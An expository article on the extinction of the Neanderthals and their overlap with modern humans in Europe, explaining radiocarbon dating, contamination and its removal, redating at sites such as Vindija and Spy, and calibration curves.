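# When the Neanderthals disappeared and how long they overlapped with modern humans

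## Who the Neanderthals were and what "overlap" means

Neanderthals were a human population that lived in Europe and western Asia and disappeared about 40,000 years ago. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, date them to at least 430,000 years ago. The name comes from the Neander Valley in Germany, where quarry workers found a strange-looking skull in 1856. Excavators have since recovered the remains of hundreds of individuals. Villa and Roebroeks (2014), in *Neandertal Demise*, trace their range from Portugal to the Altai mountains of central Asia, and from the bed of the North Sea to caves in Israel.

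Modern humans (*Homo sapiens*) evolved in Africa about 300,000 years ago. According to Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals?*, a February 2026 survey of the field, their line and the Neanderthals' last shared an ancestor between 600,000 and 800,000 years ago. Neanderthals had sturdier bodies and larger faces than modern humans. The two groups still had children together, and every living population that geneticists have studied carries some Neanderthal DNA.

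As far as the finds show, Neanderthals were the only people in Europe 60,000 years ago. Modern humans entered in stages. *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap between Homo sapiens* (Djakovic, Key and Soressi, 2022) describes a possible brief visit to south-eastern France around 54,000 years ago, better evidence from Bulgaria and the Czech Republic by 47,000 to 45,000 years ago, and a lasting settlement of western Europe from about 42,000 years ago. Modern humans occupied the whole continent by about 37,500 years ago, according to *Analysis of Site Formation and Assemblage Integrity*, a 2015 paper on an Italian cave. Neanderthals also lived in Asia until late. *The discovery of an in situ Neanderthal remain* reports a milk tooth from the Zagros mountains of Iran, provisionally dated to between 43,600 and 41,500 years ago, but notes that most of the evidence on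 the extinction comes from western Eurasia.

In the 1990s and early 2000s, many researchers believed that Neanderthals had survived until about 30,000 years ago or later. Evidence from Croatia and southern Iberia supported this view. *Direct radiocarbon dates for Vindija G1 and Velika Pećina* (Smith, Trinkaus and colleagues, 1999) dated two Neanderthal bones from Vindija Cave in Croatia to about 28,000 and 29,000 radiocarbon years. According to *A context for the last Neandertals of interior Iberia*, archaeologists from the late 1980s treated the centre and south of the peninsula as a refuge, and some claimed that Neanderthals survived in the far south until 32,000 to 28,000 years ago.

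Both lines of evidence have weakened. In 2006 Higham, Bronk Ramsey and colleagues cleaned the remaining Vindija bone powder more thoroughly and got ages of 32,000 to 33,000 radiocarbon years (*Revised direct radiocarbon dating of the Vindija G1 Upper Paleolithic Neandertals*). In 2017 Devièse, Karavanić and colleagues used an even stricter method and got ages of more than 40,000 years (*Direct dating of Neanderthal remains from the site of Vindija Cave*). New dating projects have cast similar doubt on the late dates for Iberian sites.

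### How to read the dates

The figures "30,000" and "40,000" differ partly because they are in different units. A radiocarbon age is calculated directly from the carbon-14 left in a sample, and for this period it is several thousand years younger than the calendar age. In *The last Neanderthal*, the palaeoanthropologist Jean-Jacques Hublin equates 35,000 radiocarbon years with about 40,000 calendar years. The first Vindija dates of 28,000 years were also in radiocarbon years, so the calendar age they implied was older.

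Researchers use a calibration curve to convert radiocarbon years into calendar years and write the result as "cal BP" (calibrated years before present), where "present" is 1950 by convention. "BP" alone can mean either kind of year, and in older papers it often means radiocarbon years. "Ka" stands for a thousand years, so "42 ka cal BP" is 42,000 calendar years before 1950. Some papers use "kya" or "kyr" instead.

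A calibrated date is a range with a probability attached. *Direct radiocarbon dating and genetic analyses on the purported Neanderthal mandible*, a 2016 study of remains from the Monti Lessini in northern Italy, cites a radiocarbon age from earlier work of 34,540 ± 655 for a bone from an animal in the cattle family. The ± 655 is the laboratory's estimate of its measuring error. After calibration, the bone has a 68.2% probability of being between 39,870 and 38,420 years old, and a 95.4% probability of being between 40,780 and 37,480. The second range is more than twice as wide because it has a higher probability of including the true age. Authors usually round 95.4% to 95%, so the true age will lie outside the range about one time in twenty.

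That probability covers the measurement and the curve, but not the chance that foreign carbon has got into the bone or that the bone is unrelated to the people in question. The Monti Lessini date illustrates the second problem. Researchers took the fairly young age of an animal bone as a sign that Neanderthals had survived late in the area, although the bone came from the lowest part of the deposit and the human remains came from another layer.

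### Stone tools as stand-ins for people

Most of the dates in this debate come from layers with stone tools and no human bones, because stone lasts where bone decays and every group left far more tools than skeletons. Higham and colleagues noted that human fossils are scarce from exactly the critical period, and suggested that erosion in caves or unusual treatment of the dead might explain it. The data that Djakovic and colleagues assembled for France, northern Spain and Belgium include 56 radiocarbon dates from tool-bearing layers and ten from Neanderthal bones.

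Archaeologists therefore sort tools into industries, which are recurring ways of making them, and take each industry as a proxy for a population. Radiocarbon dating doesn't work on stone, so laboratories date charcoal, shell or animal bone from the same layer. Archaeologists then use the dated object to date the layer, the layer to date the industry, and the industry to infer who lived there at that time. An error at any step can lead to the wrong date or the wrong population.

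The Mousterian is the stone tool industry of the European Neanderthals. It began well before 60,000 years ago and ended around 40,000 years ago. Its makers relied largely on flakes struck from carefully prepared stone cores. *Testing the Hypothesis of Fire Use for Ecosystem Management*, from 2010, reports a large consensus that only Neanderthals made it in Europe. *Buca della Iena and Grotta del Capriolo*, a 2025 study of two Italian sites, reports that the only human remains known from Italy's late Mousterian are Neanderthal. That phase mostly falls between 45,000 and 42,000 years ago.

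Several tool industries fall between the Mousterian and the full settlement by modern humans. The Initial Upper Palaeolithic, best known in Europe from Bacho Kiro Cave in Bulgaria, dates to about 47,000 to 44,000 years ago. Researchers increasingly attribute it to a first migration of modern humans who left no detectable genetic trace in today's Europeans. A single milk tooth, found in a layer with similar tools at Grotte Mandrin in south-eastern France, may push this early presence back to 54,000 years ago.

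*The intrusive nature of the Châtelperronian in the Iberian Peninsula* describes the Châtelperronian as extending from the Paris Basin to northern Iberia. Djakovic and colleagues' model dates its start to between 45,300 and 44,200 years ago and its end to between 41,100 and 40,100 years ago. Most specialists think its makers, who produced blades and points with one blunted edge, were late Neanderthals, but some dispute this.

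Italy and Greece have the Uluzzian instead, which lasted about five thousand years, according to *From Neandertals to modern humans*. Its oldest layer at Grotta del Cavallo in southern Italy has shell beads between 45,000 and 43,400 years old. Its hallmark is small crescent-shaped pieces that are usually smaller than Châtelperronian points, as *The Middle-to-Upper Paleolithic transition occupations from Cova Foradada* notes. The Uluzzian is usually attributed to modern humans because of two milk teeth from Cavallo, but critics doubt that the teeth belong to the Uluzzian layer.

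The Protoaurignacian industry marks the lasting settlement of western Europe by modern humans. It appears in Italy, southern France and northern Spain from about 42,000 years ago, with blades, bladelets, bone tools and ornaments. At every site with both industries, the Protoaurignacian lies above the Châtelperronian.

Some of these attributions are more secure than others. In 2006 Higham and colleagues could find no clear link between modern human bones and the Aurignacian, the wider tradition to which the Protoaurignacian belongs, before about 34,000 radiocarbon years ago. They asked whether Neanderthals might have made much of the earlier Aurignacian, and warned against equating a culture with a biological population, since a way of making tools can spread without its makers. The case for modern human makers was stronger by 2017, when Hublin could state that the Aurignacian had so far yielded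 only modern human remains. Within Europe, the Mousterian is now a fairly safe proxy for Neanderthals and the Aurignacian for modern humans. The attributions of the Châtelperronian and the Uluzzian depend on a handful of fossils, and a change of attribution would move thousands of years of occupation from one population to the other.

### Three meanings of overlap

Researchers use "overlap" to mean three different things, and much of the apparent disagreement about how long it lasted comes from mixing them up. Continental overlap means that Neanderthals and modern humans both lived somewhere in Europe at the same time. Regional overlap means that both lived in the same region at the same time. Contact means that groups from the two populations met.

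Two populations can overlap on a continent without ever meeting. On a hypothetical continent with only two valleys, Neanderthals die out in the eastern valley 47,000 years ago, and modern humans arrive there 46,000 years ago. In the western valley, Neanderthals survive until 41,000 years ago, and modern humans arrive 40,000 years ago. Both populations live on the continent from 46,000 to 41,000 years ago, a continental overlap of 5,000 years, but they never share a valley or meet. If modern humans had instead reached the western valley 42,000 years ago, there would be a regional overlap of 1,000 years. This still wouldn't prove contact, because one group might have kept to the upper valley and the other to the coast.

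Belgium is a real example of this. Many Neanderthal remains from the Meuse Basin date to 45,000 years ago or later, when modern humans already lived in central Europe, and Bossoms Mesa and colleagues accept an overlap in northwestern Europe as a whole from about 47,000 years ago. Within Belgium, however, radiocarbon dates on bone tools suggest that Neanderthals were gone before modern humans arrived, so whether the two groups overlapped depends on the size of the region considered. The team found no recent modern human ancestry in any of the late Neanderthal genomes it tested. This does not rule out contact, because groups can meet without having children, and any children may have grown up among modern humans.

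Some early modern humans in Romania and Bulgaria had Neanderthal ancestors only a few generations back, so the two groups did meet somewhere. But we can't tell where they met, or how long they lived side by side, from such DNA or from an estimate of their overlap across the whole continent. That estimate also depends heavily on one site. Djakovic and colleagues give five to six thousand years based on recent fossil finds, but more than 14,000 if modern humans really were at Grotte Mandrin 54,000 years ago. They call evidence for coexistence within any one region "highly elusive". Tom Higham, the archaeological scientist who led the 2006 work at Vindija, told Live Science that modern humans seem to have entered empty land in some areas and overlapped with Neanderthals in others.

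### Why the last known fossil is not the last Neanderthal

Only a tiny share of any population turns into fossils, and excavators find only a small share of those, so the last individual is almost certainly not among them. Palaeontologists call this the Signor–Lipps effect, after Philip Signor and Jere Lipps, who described it in 1982. If a dwindling population leaves one findable bone every 500 years, the youngest bone will typically be some centuries older than the last death. Similarly, the oldest known site of an arriving population is almost always younger than its first settlement.

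The archaeologist Todd Surovell (2026), in *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations*, measured both errors in a simulation modelled loosely on Ice Age North America. A hundred people arrive 13,500 years ago among 100,000 large animals, multiply by up to 1% a year and hunt the animals to extinction in 514 years. Surovell then removed part of the remains to simulate loss over time, drew 30 dates at random from the archaeological sites and 30 from the animal bones, and repeated the draw a thousand times. The youngest bone typically missed the extinction by 58 years, while the oldest site missed the arrival by 486 years. In more than half of the cases he examined, the animals seemed to have vanished before the people came, although the two had coexisted for over five centuries. Even with 500 dates of each kind, the oldest site was typically 179 years too young.

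The 58-year figure should not be applied to Neanderthals. Surovell's animals are abundant until shortly before the end and then collapse, which leaves many bones from close to the extinction. Neanderthals lived in small groups, and a sparse population leaves few remains. But for Neanderthals too, the lack of an overlap in a small sample is poor evidence that there was none.

It also follows that no single date can establish an overlap. Let *A* be the date when modern humans arrived in a region and *E* the date when its Neanderthals ended, both in years ago. The length of the overlap is

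*A* − *E*,

and a negative result means a gap. A very late Neanderthal shows nothing by itself, because modern humans may have come later still. The oldest known site makes *A* too small and the youngest known Neanderthal makes *E* too large, so incomplete finds always shorten the apparent overlap. Faulty dates can lengthen it: modern carbon in a Neanderthal bone makes *E* too small. Disturbed ground can even suggest contact, as at Vindija, where Neanderthal bones lay in one layer with bone points of an Aurignacian type and Hublin suspects that the layers had mixed.

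Each of the two dates is also a range. In the models of Djakovic and colleagues for France and its neighbours, the Protoaurignacian begins between 42,873 and 41,747 years ago, and directly dated Neanderthal remains end between 41,757 and 39,859 years ago. The latest arrival and the earliest end would leave a gap of ten years between the Neanderthals and the Protoaurignacian, while the earliest arrival and the latest end would give an overlap of about 3,000 years, but both extremes are unlikely.

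## Why old bones dated too young, and how laboratories clean them

The first ages for the Vindija bones were too young mainly because of contamination. A bone from one of the last Neanderthals holds so little carbon-14 that a trace of younger carbon, from soil, glue or handling, can make it appear thousands of years younger. Since the 1970s chemists have found better ways to remove that trace, and the bones' measured ages have tended to rise with each improvement.

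### Decay and the age formula

Cosmic rays constantly produce carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, in the upper atmosphere. Plants absorb it as carbon dioxide and animals get it from their food, so a living body contains about the same proportion of it as the air. After death the supply stops, and the carbon-14 decays to nitrogen, with half of it gone after about 5,700 years. Ordinary carbon doesn't decay, so the proportion of carbon-14 falls steadily with time.

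A laboratory burns the cleaned sample, turns its carbon into graphite and counts the carbon-14 atoms in an accelerator mass spectrometer, a machine that separates atoms by weight. The result is *F*, the sample's carbon-14 as a fraction of the modern level. The radiocarbon age in years is

*t* = −8033 ln *F*,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The number 8,033 is the average life of a carbon-14 atom in years, based on a half-life of 5,568 years from the early days of the method. Later measurements put the half-life nearer 5,730 years, but laboratories keep the old value so that their results stay comparable, and calibration corrects for the difference.

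A sample 2,000 radiocarbon years old has 78% of the modern carbon-14 level. At 40,000 years it has 0.69%, and at 50,000 years 0.20%. An error in *F* of 0.1% of the modern level therefore shifts the date of a 2,000-year-old sample by about ten years, but that of a 40,000-year-old sample by almost 1,200.

The method also stops working beyond a certain age. By convention, laboratories report a definite age only if *F* is larger than twice its measurement error. Otherwise, they report a minimum age, such as "older than 51,700". Higham, Jacobi and Bronk Ramsey (2006), in *AMS Radiocarbon Dating of Ancient Bone Using Ultrafiltration*, calculate that reporting a definite age above 50,000 years requires a measurement error of no more than 0.1% of the modern level.

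### What 1% of modern carbon does

Suppose a bone is 50,000 radiocarbon years old, and 1% of the carbon in the sample is modern. The measured fraction is then

*F* = 0.99 × 0.00198 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01196,

and the formula turns this into an age of about 35,600 years. The contaminant makes up a hundredth of the carbon but supplies five-sixths of the carbon-14. For a bone with a true age of 40,000 years, the same 1% gives *F* = 0.01681 and an age of about 32,800.

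Two bones 10,000 years apart therefore appear less than 3,000 years apart. Even a bone with no carbon-14 left would date to about 37,000 years if 1% of its carbon were modern. A set of badly cleaned bones can easily look like a population that survived until 30,000 to 37,000 radiocarbon years ago, whatever their true ages.

In a sample 2,000 years old, the same contamination raises *F* from 0.780 to 0.782 and makes the age only 23 years too young, which is less than the usual measuring error. A treatment that works well for Roman or medieval bones can therefore fail badly for Neanderthal ones.

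Contamination with old carbon causes much smaller errors than contamination with recent carbon. If 1% of the sample is carbon with no carbon-14 left, the measured age is about 80 years too old, however old the sample is. Large errors in this period therefore nearly always make a bone seem too young. When a stricter treatment gives an older age, that age is usually more accurate, provided the laboratory has not subtracted too much for the contamination it adds itself.

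### From bone to gelatin

Bone consists of mineral and protein, both of which contain carbon. Carbonate from groundwater gets into the mineral, and Higham and colleagues say it cannot yet be separated from the mineral's original carbon. Laboratories therefore date the main protein, collagen. A collagen molecule has three chains of about a thousand amino acids each, twisted around one another.

The standard way to extract collagen is based on a method that R. Longin published in 1971. Acid dissolves the bone's mineral and leaves a residue that is mostly collagen. Many laboratories then wash the residue in sodium hydroxide to remove some of the humic acids, which are brown decay products of plants in the soil. Next, they heat it in weakly acidic water, which at Oxford takes about 20 hours at 75 °C. The collagen chains untwist and dissolve as gelatin. A coarse filter removes whatever has not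 dissolved, and the laboratory freeze-dries the gelatin for dating.

This is enough for many bones. It can fail if humic matter has bonded chemically to the collagen, or if the remaining collagen makes up less than about 1% of the bone's weight. Higham and colleagues say that even in bones with 1% to 2% collagen, it is hard to be sure that the remaining contamination is below 0.1% to 0.2% modern carbon. Contamination of 0.1% would make a 50,000-year-old bone date about 3,300 years too young.

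### Ultrafiltration

The Oxford laboratory added a second, much finer filter in 2000, adapting a method from 1988. Its membrane holds back molecules heavier than 30 kilodaltons (about 30,000 times the weight of a hydrogen atom). An intact collagen chain weighs about 100 kilodaltons, so it stays on the membrane. Salts, amino acids from the soil and broken pieces of collagen wash through, and the laboratory dates what remains.

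Higham and colleagues tested the method on British animal bones that they expected to be too old for radiocarbon dating. A bison bone from Windy Knoll in Derbyshire had dated to 37,300 ± 1,100 years with an earlier treatment. After ultrafiltration, it dated to more than 51,700 years. The date for a wolf bone from Brean Down in Somerset went from 41,200 ± 1,600 years to more than 52,700. By the formula above, modern carbon making up 0.8% to 1% of the sample would account for the whole error in the bison bone's earlier date.

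The filters can also add carbon. Their makers coat the membranes with glycerol to keep them moist, and Bronk Ramsey and colleagues showed in 2004 that the recommended cleaning left some of it behind. The glycerol was more than 35,000 radiocarbon years old, and it shifted the ages of bones with little gelatin by about 100 to 300 years. That shift matters for a bone from the last 10,000 years, but for a Neanderthal bone it is usually smaller than the measurement error. The laboratory has since changed how it cleans the filters.

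A more serious weakness is that the filter sorts molecules only by size. It retains humic matter attached to long collagen chains, and it also retains glue made from animal bones or hides, because that glue is itself collagen.

### Charcoal

Many layers have no well-preserved bone, so archaeologists date them by charcoal, which has the same problem. The usual treatment is acid, then alkali, then acid again, which removes carbonates and most humic acids. In 1999 Michael Bird and colleagues described a harsher treatment called acid-base-oxidation. After the acid and alkali, the laboratory leaves the charcoal for hours in a strongly oxidising solution of dichromate in sulphuric acid, which destroys all but the most resistant carbon. It then burns the remainder in steps at rising temperatures and dates only the gas from the hottest step. A large part of the charcoal can dissolve before dating.

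### Dating a single amino acid

In hydroxyproline dating, the laboratory breaks collagen into its amino acids and separates them in a chromatography column, where different amino acids travel at different speeds. It then collects and dates only the hydroxyproline. Because this amino acid occurs almost exclusively in mammalian collagen, the dated sample should exclude carbon from soil, wax or synthetic varnish.

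Hydroxyproline accounts for 13% of the carbon in mammalian collagen, according to the University of Oxford's announcement of the new Vindija dates, so a laboratory that dates only hydroxyproline discards about seven-eighths of the carbon it has extracted. The smaller sample contains fewer carbon-14 atoms to count, which increases the measurement error.

The modern human burials at Sungir in Russia were an early test of hydroxyproline dating. Archaeologists believe the graves are close in age, but *New Hydroxyproline Radiocarbon Dates from Sungir, Russia* (Nalawade-Chavan, McCullagh and Hedges, 2014) lists earlier results ranging from 19,160 ± 270 to 28,800 ± 240 radiocarbon years. With hydroxyproline, two of the skeletons and a mammoth bone from the site all dated to about 30,000. This agreement is good evidence that the method removed contamination that earlier treatments had left in.

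### How a laboratory checks a sample

Laboratories first check how much collagen the bone yields. Higham and colleagues report in their paper on Vindija that, in the Oxford laboratory's experience, the quality of purified collagen declines when it makes up less than 1% of the bone's weight or totals less than 5 milligrams.

A second check is the ratio of carbon to nitrogen atoms, which is just under 3.2 in fresh bone. The laboratory accepts values from 2.9 to 3.5. Foreign carbon raises the ratio, and chemical decay of the protein can lower it. The expected ratio for hydroxyproline is 5, because the molecule has five carbon atoms and one nitrogen atom.

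This check catches only heavy contamination. If 1% of the carbon comes from a substance without nitrogen, the ratio rises only from 3.2 to 3.23, well inside the accepted range, but that 1% can make a bone date 14,000 years too young. The substance would have to supply almost 9% of the carbon to push the ratio past the upper limit of 3.5, and collagen glue would not change the ratio at all.

Laboratories also measure how much carbon they add themselves. Oxford regularly treats two Alaskan bison bones that are more than 60,000 years old and should contain no measurable carbon-14. Any carbon-14 it finds in them must have come from the treatment or the machine, so it subtracts that amount from other samples. It also repeats the whole process on one sample in twenty to check whether the quoted errors are realistic.

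### Vindija

The two young Vindija bones are a fragment of skull and a lower jaw. The first date for the skull fragment, 28,020 ± 360 radiocarbon years, came from collagen with a carbon-to-nitrogen ratio of 3.2, which laboratories consider ideal.

Other Neanderthal bones from the cave had already given older dates. The 2004 genetic study *No Evidence of Neandertal mtDNA Contribution to Early Modern Humans* reports an age of 38,310 ± 2,130 years for one bone and more than 42,000 for another. But the cave has several layers, so these older dates did not prove that the two young ones were wrong.

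For the 2006 redating, Higham and colleagues had only 230 milligrams of powder left from the skull fragment and 129 from the jaw. Unfiltered gelatin from the skull fragment again dated to about 29,000 years. The team then redissolved part of that gelatin and ultrafiltered it. The large molecules dated to 32,400 ± 800 years and the small ones to 31,390 ± 220. The difference was too small to be significant, so the filter had evidently not separated clean material from contaminated material.

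The jaw was worse, with a ratio of 4.1 before ultrafiltration and 4.3 afterwards. A contaminant with large molecules, probably humic matter from the sediment, had therefore stayed on the membrane with the collagen. The team got an age of 32,400 ± 1,800 but didn't claim it was accurate.

Cave bear bones from the same level gave some support to the new Neanderthal ages. Earlier dating had given the bears ages of 18,280, 33,000 and 46,800 years. The team dismissed the first as too young for the level and thought the last was either faulty or from a bone that came from the level below. The middle one agreed well with the Neanderthal ages, and the team concluded that the level dated to around 32,000 to 34,000 radiocarbon years ago, perhaps somewhat earlier.

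That agreement turned out to be misleading, since hydroxyproline from the same two Neanderthals gave Devièse and colleagues ages of more than 40,000 years. The 2006 samples needed little contamination to look too young. As the worked example above shows, 1% of modern carbon makes a 40,000-year-old bone look 32,800 years old. About 2.4% would have been enough to produce the skull fragment's original date.

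The team also analysed collagen from the cave's unidentified bone fragments to look for more human remains, and DNA confirmed that one fragment was Neanderthal. It dated to 46,200 ± 1,500 years. Only one of six bone points from the upper layers still had enough collagen to date, and it dated to 29,500 ± 400 years. If both sets of dates are right, the point is more than 10,000 years younger than the Neanderthals. That supports the suspicion that the layers had mixed, though Devièse and colleagues say more work is needed to show this definitively.

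### Spy and its neighbours

In Belgium, museum treatment added to the contamination from the soil. Workers dug up the first Neanderthal bones at Spy Cave in 1885 and 1886, and later searches of the site and of museum collections found more. Twelve earlier radiocarbon dates on these bones ranged from about 42,000 to 28,000 calendar years ago. Several fell in a gap of about 4,000 years between Belgium's last Mousterian and its first Aurignacian, which suggested that a late group of Neanderthals had lived on in an otherwise empty region.

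In *Reevaluating the timing of Neanderthal disappearance in Northwest Europe* (2021), Devièse, Abrams and colleagues redated four specimens from Spy and one each from the caves of Engis and Fonds-de-Forêt. The ages below are in radiocarbon years.

| Specimen | Earlier ages | Hydroxyproline age |
|---|---|---|
| Spy, shoulder blade | 23,880 ± 240; 24,730 ± 240; 31,810 ± 250 | 33,700 ± 550 (rejected) |
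| Spy, vertebra | 36,250 ± 500 | 41,600 ± 2,400 |
| Spy, child's milk tooth | 33,950 ± 550; 33,450 ± 600 | 41,700 ± 2,300 |
| Spy, molar | 34,650 ± 600 | 41,500 ± 1,800 |
| Spy, jaw fragment holding that molar | 35,810 +260/−240 | 37,700 ± 2,200 |
| Engis, child | 26,820 ± 340; 27,670 ± 140; 30,460 ± 210 (skull) | 39,900 ± 1,700 (milk tooth) |
| Fonds-de-Forêt, thigh bone | none listed | 38,800 ± 900; 39,500 ± 1,100 |

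The shoulder blade is the only failure. Its new date was almost 10,000 years older than the youngest of its earlier dates, but still far younger than the dates for the other bones. Nineteenth-century curators often strengthened bones with glue, so the team suspected glue and tested the shoulder blade for DNA. They found none from an ancient human. Between 9.7% and 12.8% of the fragments of mitochondrial DNA (the small genome inherited through the mother) came from the cattle family, with little of the chemical damage that DNA builds up over thousands of years. The rest came from recent people. Someone had evidently soaked the bone in cattle glue, which also contains hydroxyproline, and no treatment can separate that from the Neanderthal's. If the shoulder blade is as old as the vertebra, only about 1% of its hydroxyproline would need to have come from glue to produce the date of 33,700.

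The thigh bone from Fonds-de-Forêt also had a suspicious shine, but the team found paraffin and a synthetic resin on it, neither of which contains hydroxyproline. The bone had no animal DNA, its own mitochondrial DNA was Neanderthal, and dates from two separate preparations agreed within their margins of error.

The vertebra gives the strongest reason to doubt ultrafiltration. Oxford had ultrafiltered it before the first dating, yet the later date was more than 5,000 years older, a difference of a little over twice the combined measuring error. An amateur had found the bone on the slope below the cave in the early 2000s, and nobody had ever treated it with preservatives, so the contamination probably came from the soil and remained after ultrafiltration.

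Using only the hydroxyproline dates, Devièse and colleagues estimate with 95.4% probability that Neanderthals disappeared from northwestern Europe between 44,200 and 40,600 cal BP. The previous estimate for Spy was 41,210 to 37,830. The new range makes it less likely that Spy's Neanderthals made the tools of a later, transitional industry found in the same cave.

### Mezmaiskaya

Mezmaiskaya Cave in the northern Caucasus was another supposed refuge of late Neanderthals. *Molecular analysis of Neanderthal DNA from the northern Caucasus* describes a specimen from the cave, dated to about 29,000 years, as one of the latest living Neanderthals. In *Revised age of late Neanderthal occupation*, Pinhasi, Higham and colleagues (2011) dated an infant's bones to 39,700 radiocarbon years. The two studies may concern different infants, so the difference of ten thousand years may not be a correction to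 a single bone's date. But the 2011 team also dated a series of animal bones from the infant's layer, and in a later paper on neighbouring Georgia, Pinhasi and his co-authors concluded that Neanderthals did not survive in the region after 39,000 cal BP.

University College Cork's press statement on the find, *Neanderthals died out earlier than previously thought*, gives the infant's age as "39,700 years old", but that figure is uncalibrated. In calendar years, the infant lived about 43,000 years ago. Ron Pinhasi said in Live Science's *Debate Erupts* that modern humans reached the area 4,000 to 5,000 years after the Neanderthals had gone, and that contamination had probably made other European Neanderthal remains date too young as well.

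### Clean dates or narrow ones

In *Back to the future*, radiocarbon specialists Talamo, Kromer and colleagues (2023) accept that hydroxyproline dating can help with heavily glued bones, but argue that its errors are too wide to settle when Neanderthals and modern humans interacted. They point to a Vindija bone dated by this method to 44,300 ± 1,200 years and the thigh bone from Fonds-de-Forêt at 39,500 ± 1,100. They consider any date on human bone from this period too inaccurate for this purpose if its error is above 500 years.

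After calibration, the thigh bone's range at 68.3% probability is about 1,700 years wide and includes the ranges of two modern humans from Bacho Kiro Cave in Bulgaria. Nobody can tell from these dates whether the Belgian Neanderthal lived before, after or at the same time as either of them. The molar and the jaw fragment from Spy belong to one person, but their hydroxyproline ages differ by 3,800 years. The errors are so wide that the two results still count as consistent.

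Talamo and colleagues also dispute that hydroxyproline is needed for an accurate result. Two other Neanderthal bones from Vindija, whose collagen a laboratory in Leipzig had ultrafiltered, dated to 44,450 ± 550 and 44,500 ± 600 years. These ages are almost the same as the hydroxyproline age, with half the error. The comparison involves three different bones, so it doesn't test the two methods on the same material, but it shows that ultrafiltration can produce old and consistent ages when the collagen is good.

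The case for hydroxyproline dating rests on bones that ultrafiltration failed to clean. A date's quoted error leaves out missed contamination, so it can be badly misleading. The first date for the Vindija skull fragment had a quoted error of only 360 years but was wrong by at least 12,000. Devièse and colleagues, writing two years before their critics, consider hydroxyproline the most reliable method available and want all Palaeolithic human remains redated with it and DNA-tested for animal glue. The DNA test is needed because neither method can remove collagen glue. Talamo and colleagues concede that hydroxyproline helps with glued bones, but this applies only to wax, resin and other substances without collagen.

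The narrower ultrafiltered dates seem the better choice for well-preserved bones with no history of museum treatment. If a bone is poorly preserved or has been treated, a date with a wide error range is better than a precise one that may be thousands of years too young. Repeated measurements can narrow the error. Averaging the two results for the Fonds-de-Forêt thigh bone, weighted by their errors, gives about 39,100 ± 700 radiocarbon years. But each measurement destroys more of the fossil, and 700 years is still a large error if the overlap in a region lasted only one or two thousand years.

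The same contamination affects the bones of early modern humans, so better cleaning can make them date older too and doesn't automatically shorten the overlap. A jaw fragment from Kent's Cavern in England, usually attributed to a modern human, first dated to 30,900 ± 900 radiocarbon years. Ultrafiltered animal bones from above and below it later suggested an age of 35,000 to 37,000 radiocarbon years. Devièse and colleagues warn that the accepted age of the modern human from Peştera cu Oase in Romania, one of those with a recent Neanderthal ancestor, may be only a minimum. That age is 41,000 to 39,000 cal BP, and nobody had dated his hydroxyproline when they wrote.

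## Turning radiocarbon ages into calendar years

Even after a bone has been cleaned, its radiocarbon age must be calibrated to give a calendar age. The formula for radiocarbon age assumes that every animal started out with the modern level of carbon-14, but the level in the atmosphere has varied. Calibration curves correct for that variation, and revisions to them can change the results. For one well-known pair of fossils, the 2020 curve (IntCal20) gives an overlap about a thousand years shorter than the 2013 curve (IntCal13).

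### Why atmospheric carbon-14 varied

The first convincing evidence that atmospheric carbon-14 had varied came from tree rings of known age. Hessel de Vries of the University of Groningen measured such rings in 1958 and found variations of up to 1% over the previous 400 years, according to *Evolution of Radiocarbon Calibration* (Reimer, 2021).

The variation has two main causes. The first is the strength of the magnetic fields of the Sun and the Earth, which deflect many cosmic rays because most are charged particles. When either field weakens, more cosmic rays reach the atmosphere and produce more carbon-14. The second is the ocean, which holds far more carbon than the air. When it absorbs less carbon-14, more stays in the atmosphere.

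Let *a* be the atmosphere's carbon-14 level when an animal died, as a multiple of the modern level, and let *T* be the number of calendar years since then. With the more accurate half-life of 5,730 years, a carbon-14 atom lives for 8,267 years on average, so the fraction left today is *F* = *a* e^(−*T*/8267). Putting this into the laboratories' age formula gives

*t* = 0.972 *T* − 8033 ln *a*.

About 41,000 years ago the atmosphere held roughly 70% more carbon-14 than the modern standard, so *a* was 1.7. An animal that died then has a radiocarbon age of about 39,850 − 4,260, or 35,600 years. The extra carbon-14 accounts for about 4,300 years of the difference between the radiocarbon age and the true age, and the outdated half-life accounts for the rest.

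### The Laschamp excursion

That peak in carbon-14 coincides with the Laschamp excursion, an episode about 41,000 years ago when the Earth's magnetic field became very weak. Polar ice from the same time contains unusually high amounts of beryllium-10, another product of cosmic rays.

The years before the peak matter most for the overlap. Bard, Heaton and colleagues (2020) report in *Extended dilation of the radiocarbon time scale* that atmospheric carbon-14 was at a low about 48,000 years ago and then rose within a few thousand years by more than half the modern level. An animal that died early in this rise has less carbon-14 left than one that died later, both because it started with less and because it has been losing it for longer. The gap between their radiocarbon ages is therefore wider than the true gap. If two animals died 1,000 years apart and the atmosphere's carbon-14 rose by 10%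 in between, their radiocarbon ages differ by about 1,740 years.

Bard and colleagues measured the speed of the radiocarbon clock from the slope of the IntCal20 calibration curve, averaged over windows of 2,000 to 5,000 years. Between 48,000 and 40,000 years ago, the slope peaks at 1.5 to 2 radiocarbon years per calendar year, depending on the window. Twice the normal speed is therefore the maximum, not the average for the whole period. For most of the last 55,000 years, the clock has run too slowly because falling atmospheric carbon-14 partly offset the effect of decay.

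Calendar dates are more precise for periods when radiocarbon ages change faster than calendar years, because a measurement error of a given size then covers fewer calendar years. The date of a Neanderthal from Les Cottés in France has an error of 270 radiocarbon years, which becomes 250 calendar years with the IntCal13 calibration curve but only 160 with IntCal20.

The magnetic field may not explain the whole rise in carbon-14. In *Testing and Improving the IntCal20 Calibration Curve with Independent Records*, Muscheler, Adolphi and colleagues (2020) point out that carbon-14 started rising earlier, rose further and stayed high for longer than the beryllium-10 in Greenland ice would predict. They think the most likely reason is a change in the carbon cycle, such as weaker uptake by the ocean. Calibration doesn't depend on the cause, because it uses only the level of carbon-14 at each date.

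### Building the curve beyond the tree rings

To build a calibration curve, researchers measure carbon-14 in objects whose calendar age they know from another method. Tree rings are the best material because a tree takes its carbon straight from the air and adds one ring a year. But the continuous tree-ring record covers only about the last 13,900 years, roughly a third of the time since the last Neanderthals.

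The agreed calibration curve of 1998 ended at 24,000 years and that of 2004 at 26,000, because the records for earlier periods disagreed too much to use. In 2004 the group behind the curves also published a comparison of those records, named "NotCal04" to make clear that it was not for calibration, but Reimer reports that people used it to calibrate Palaeolithic dates anyway. The agreed curve did not reach 50,000 years until 2009, so earlier studies of the last Neanderthals had no standard way to convert their dates.

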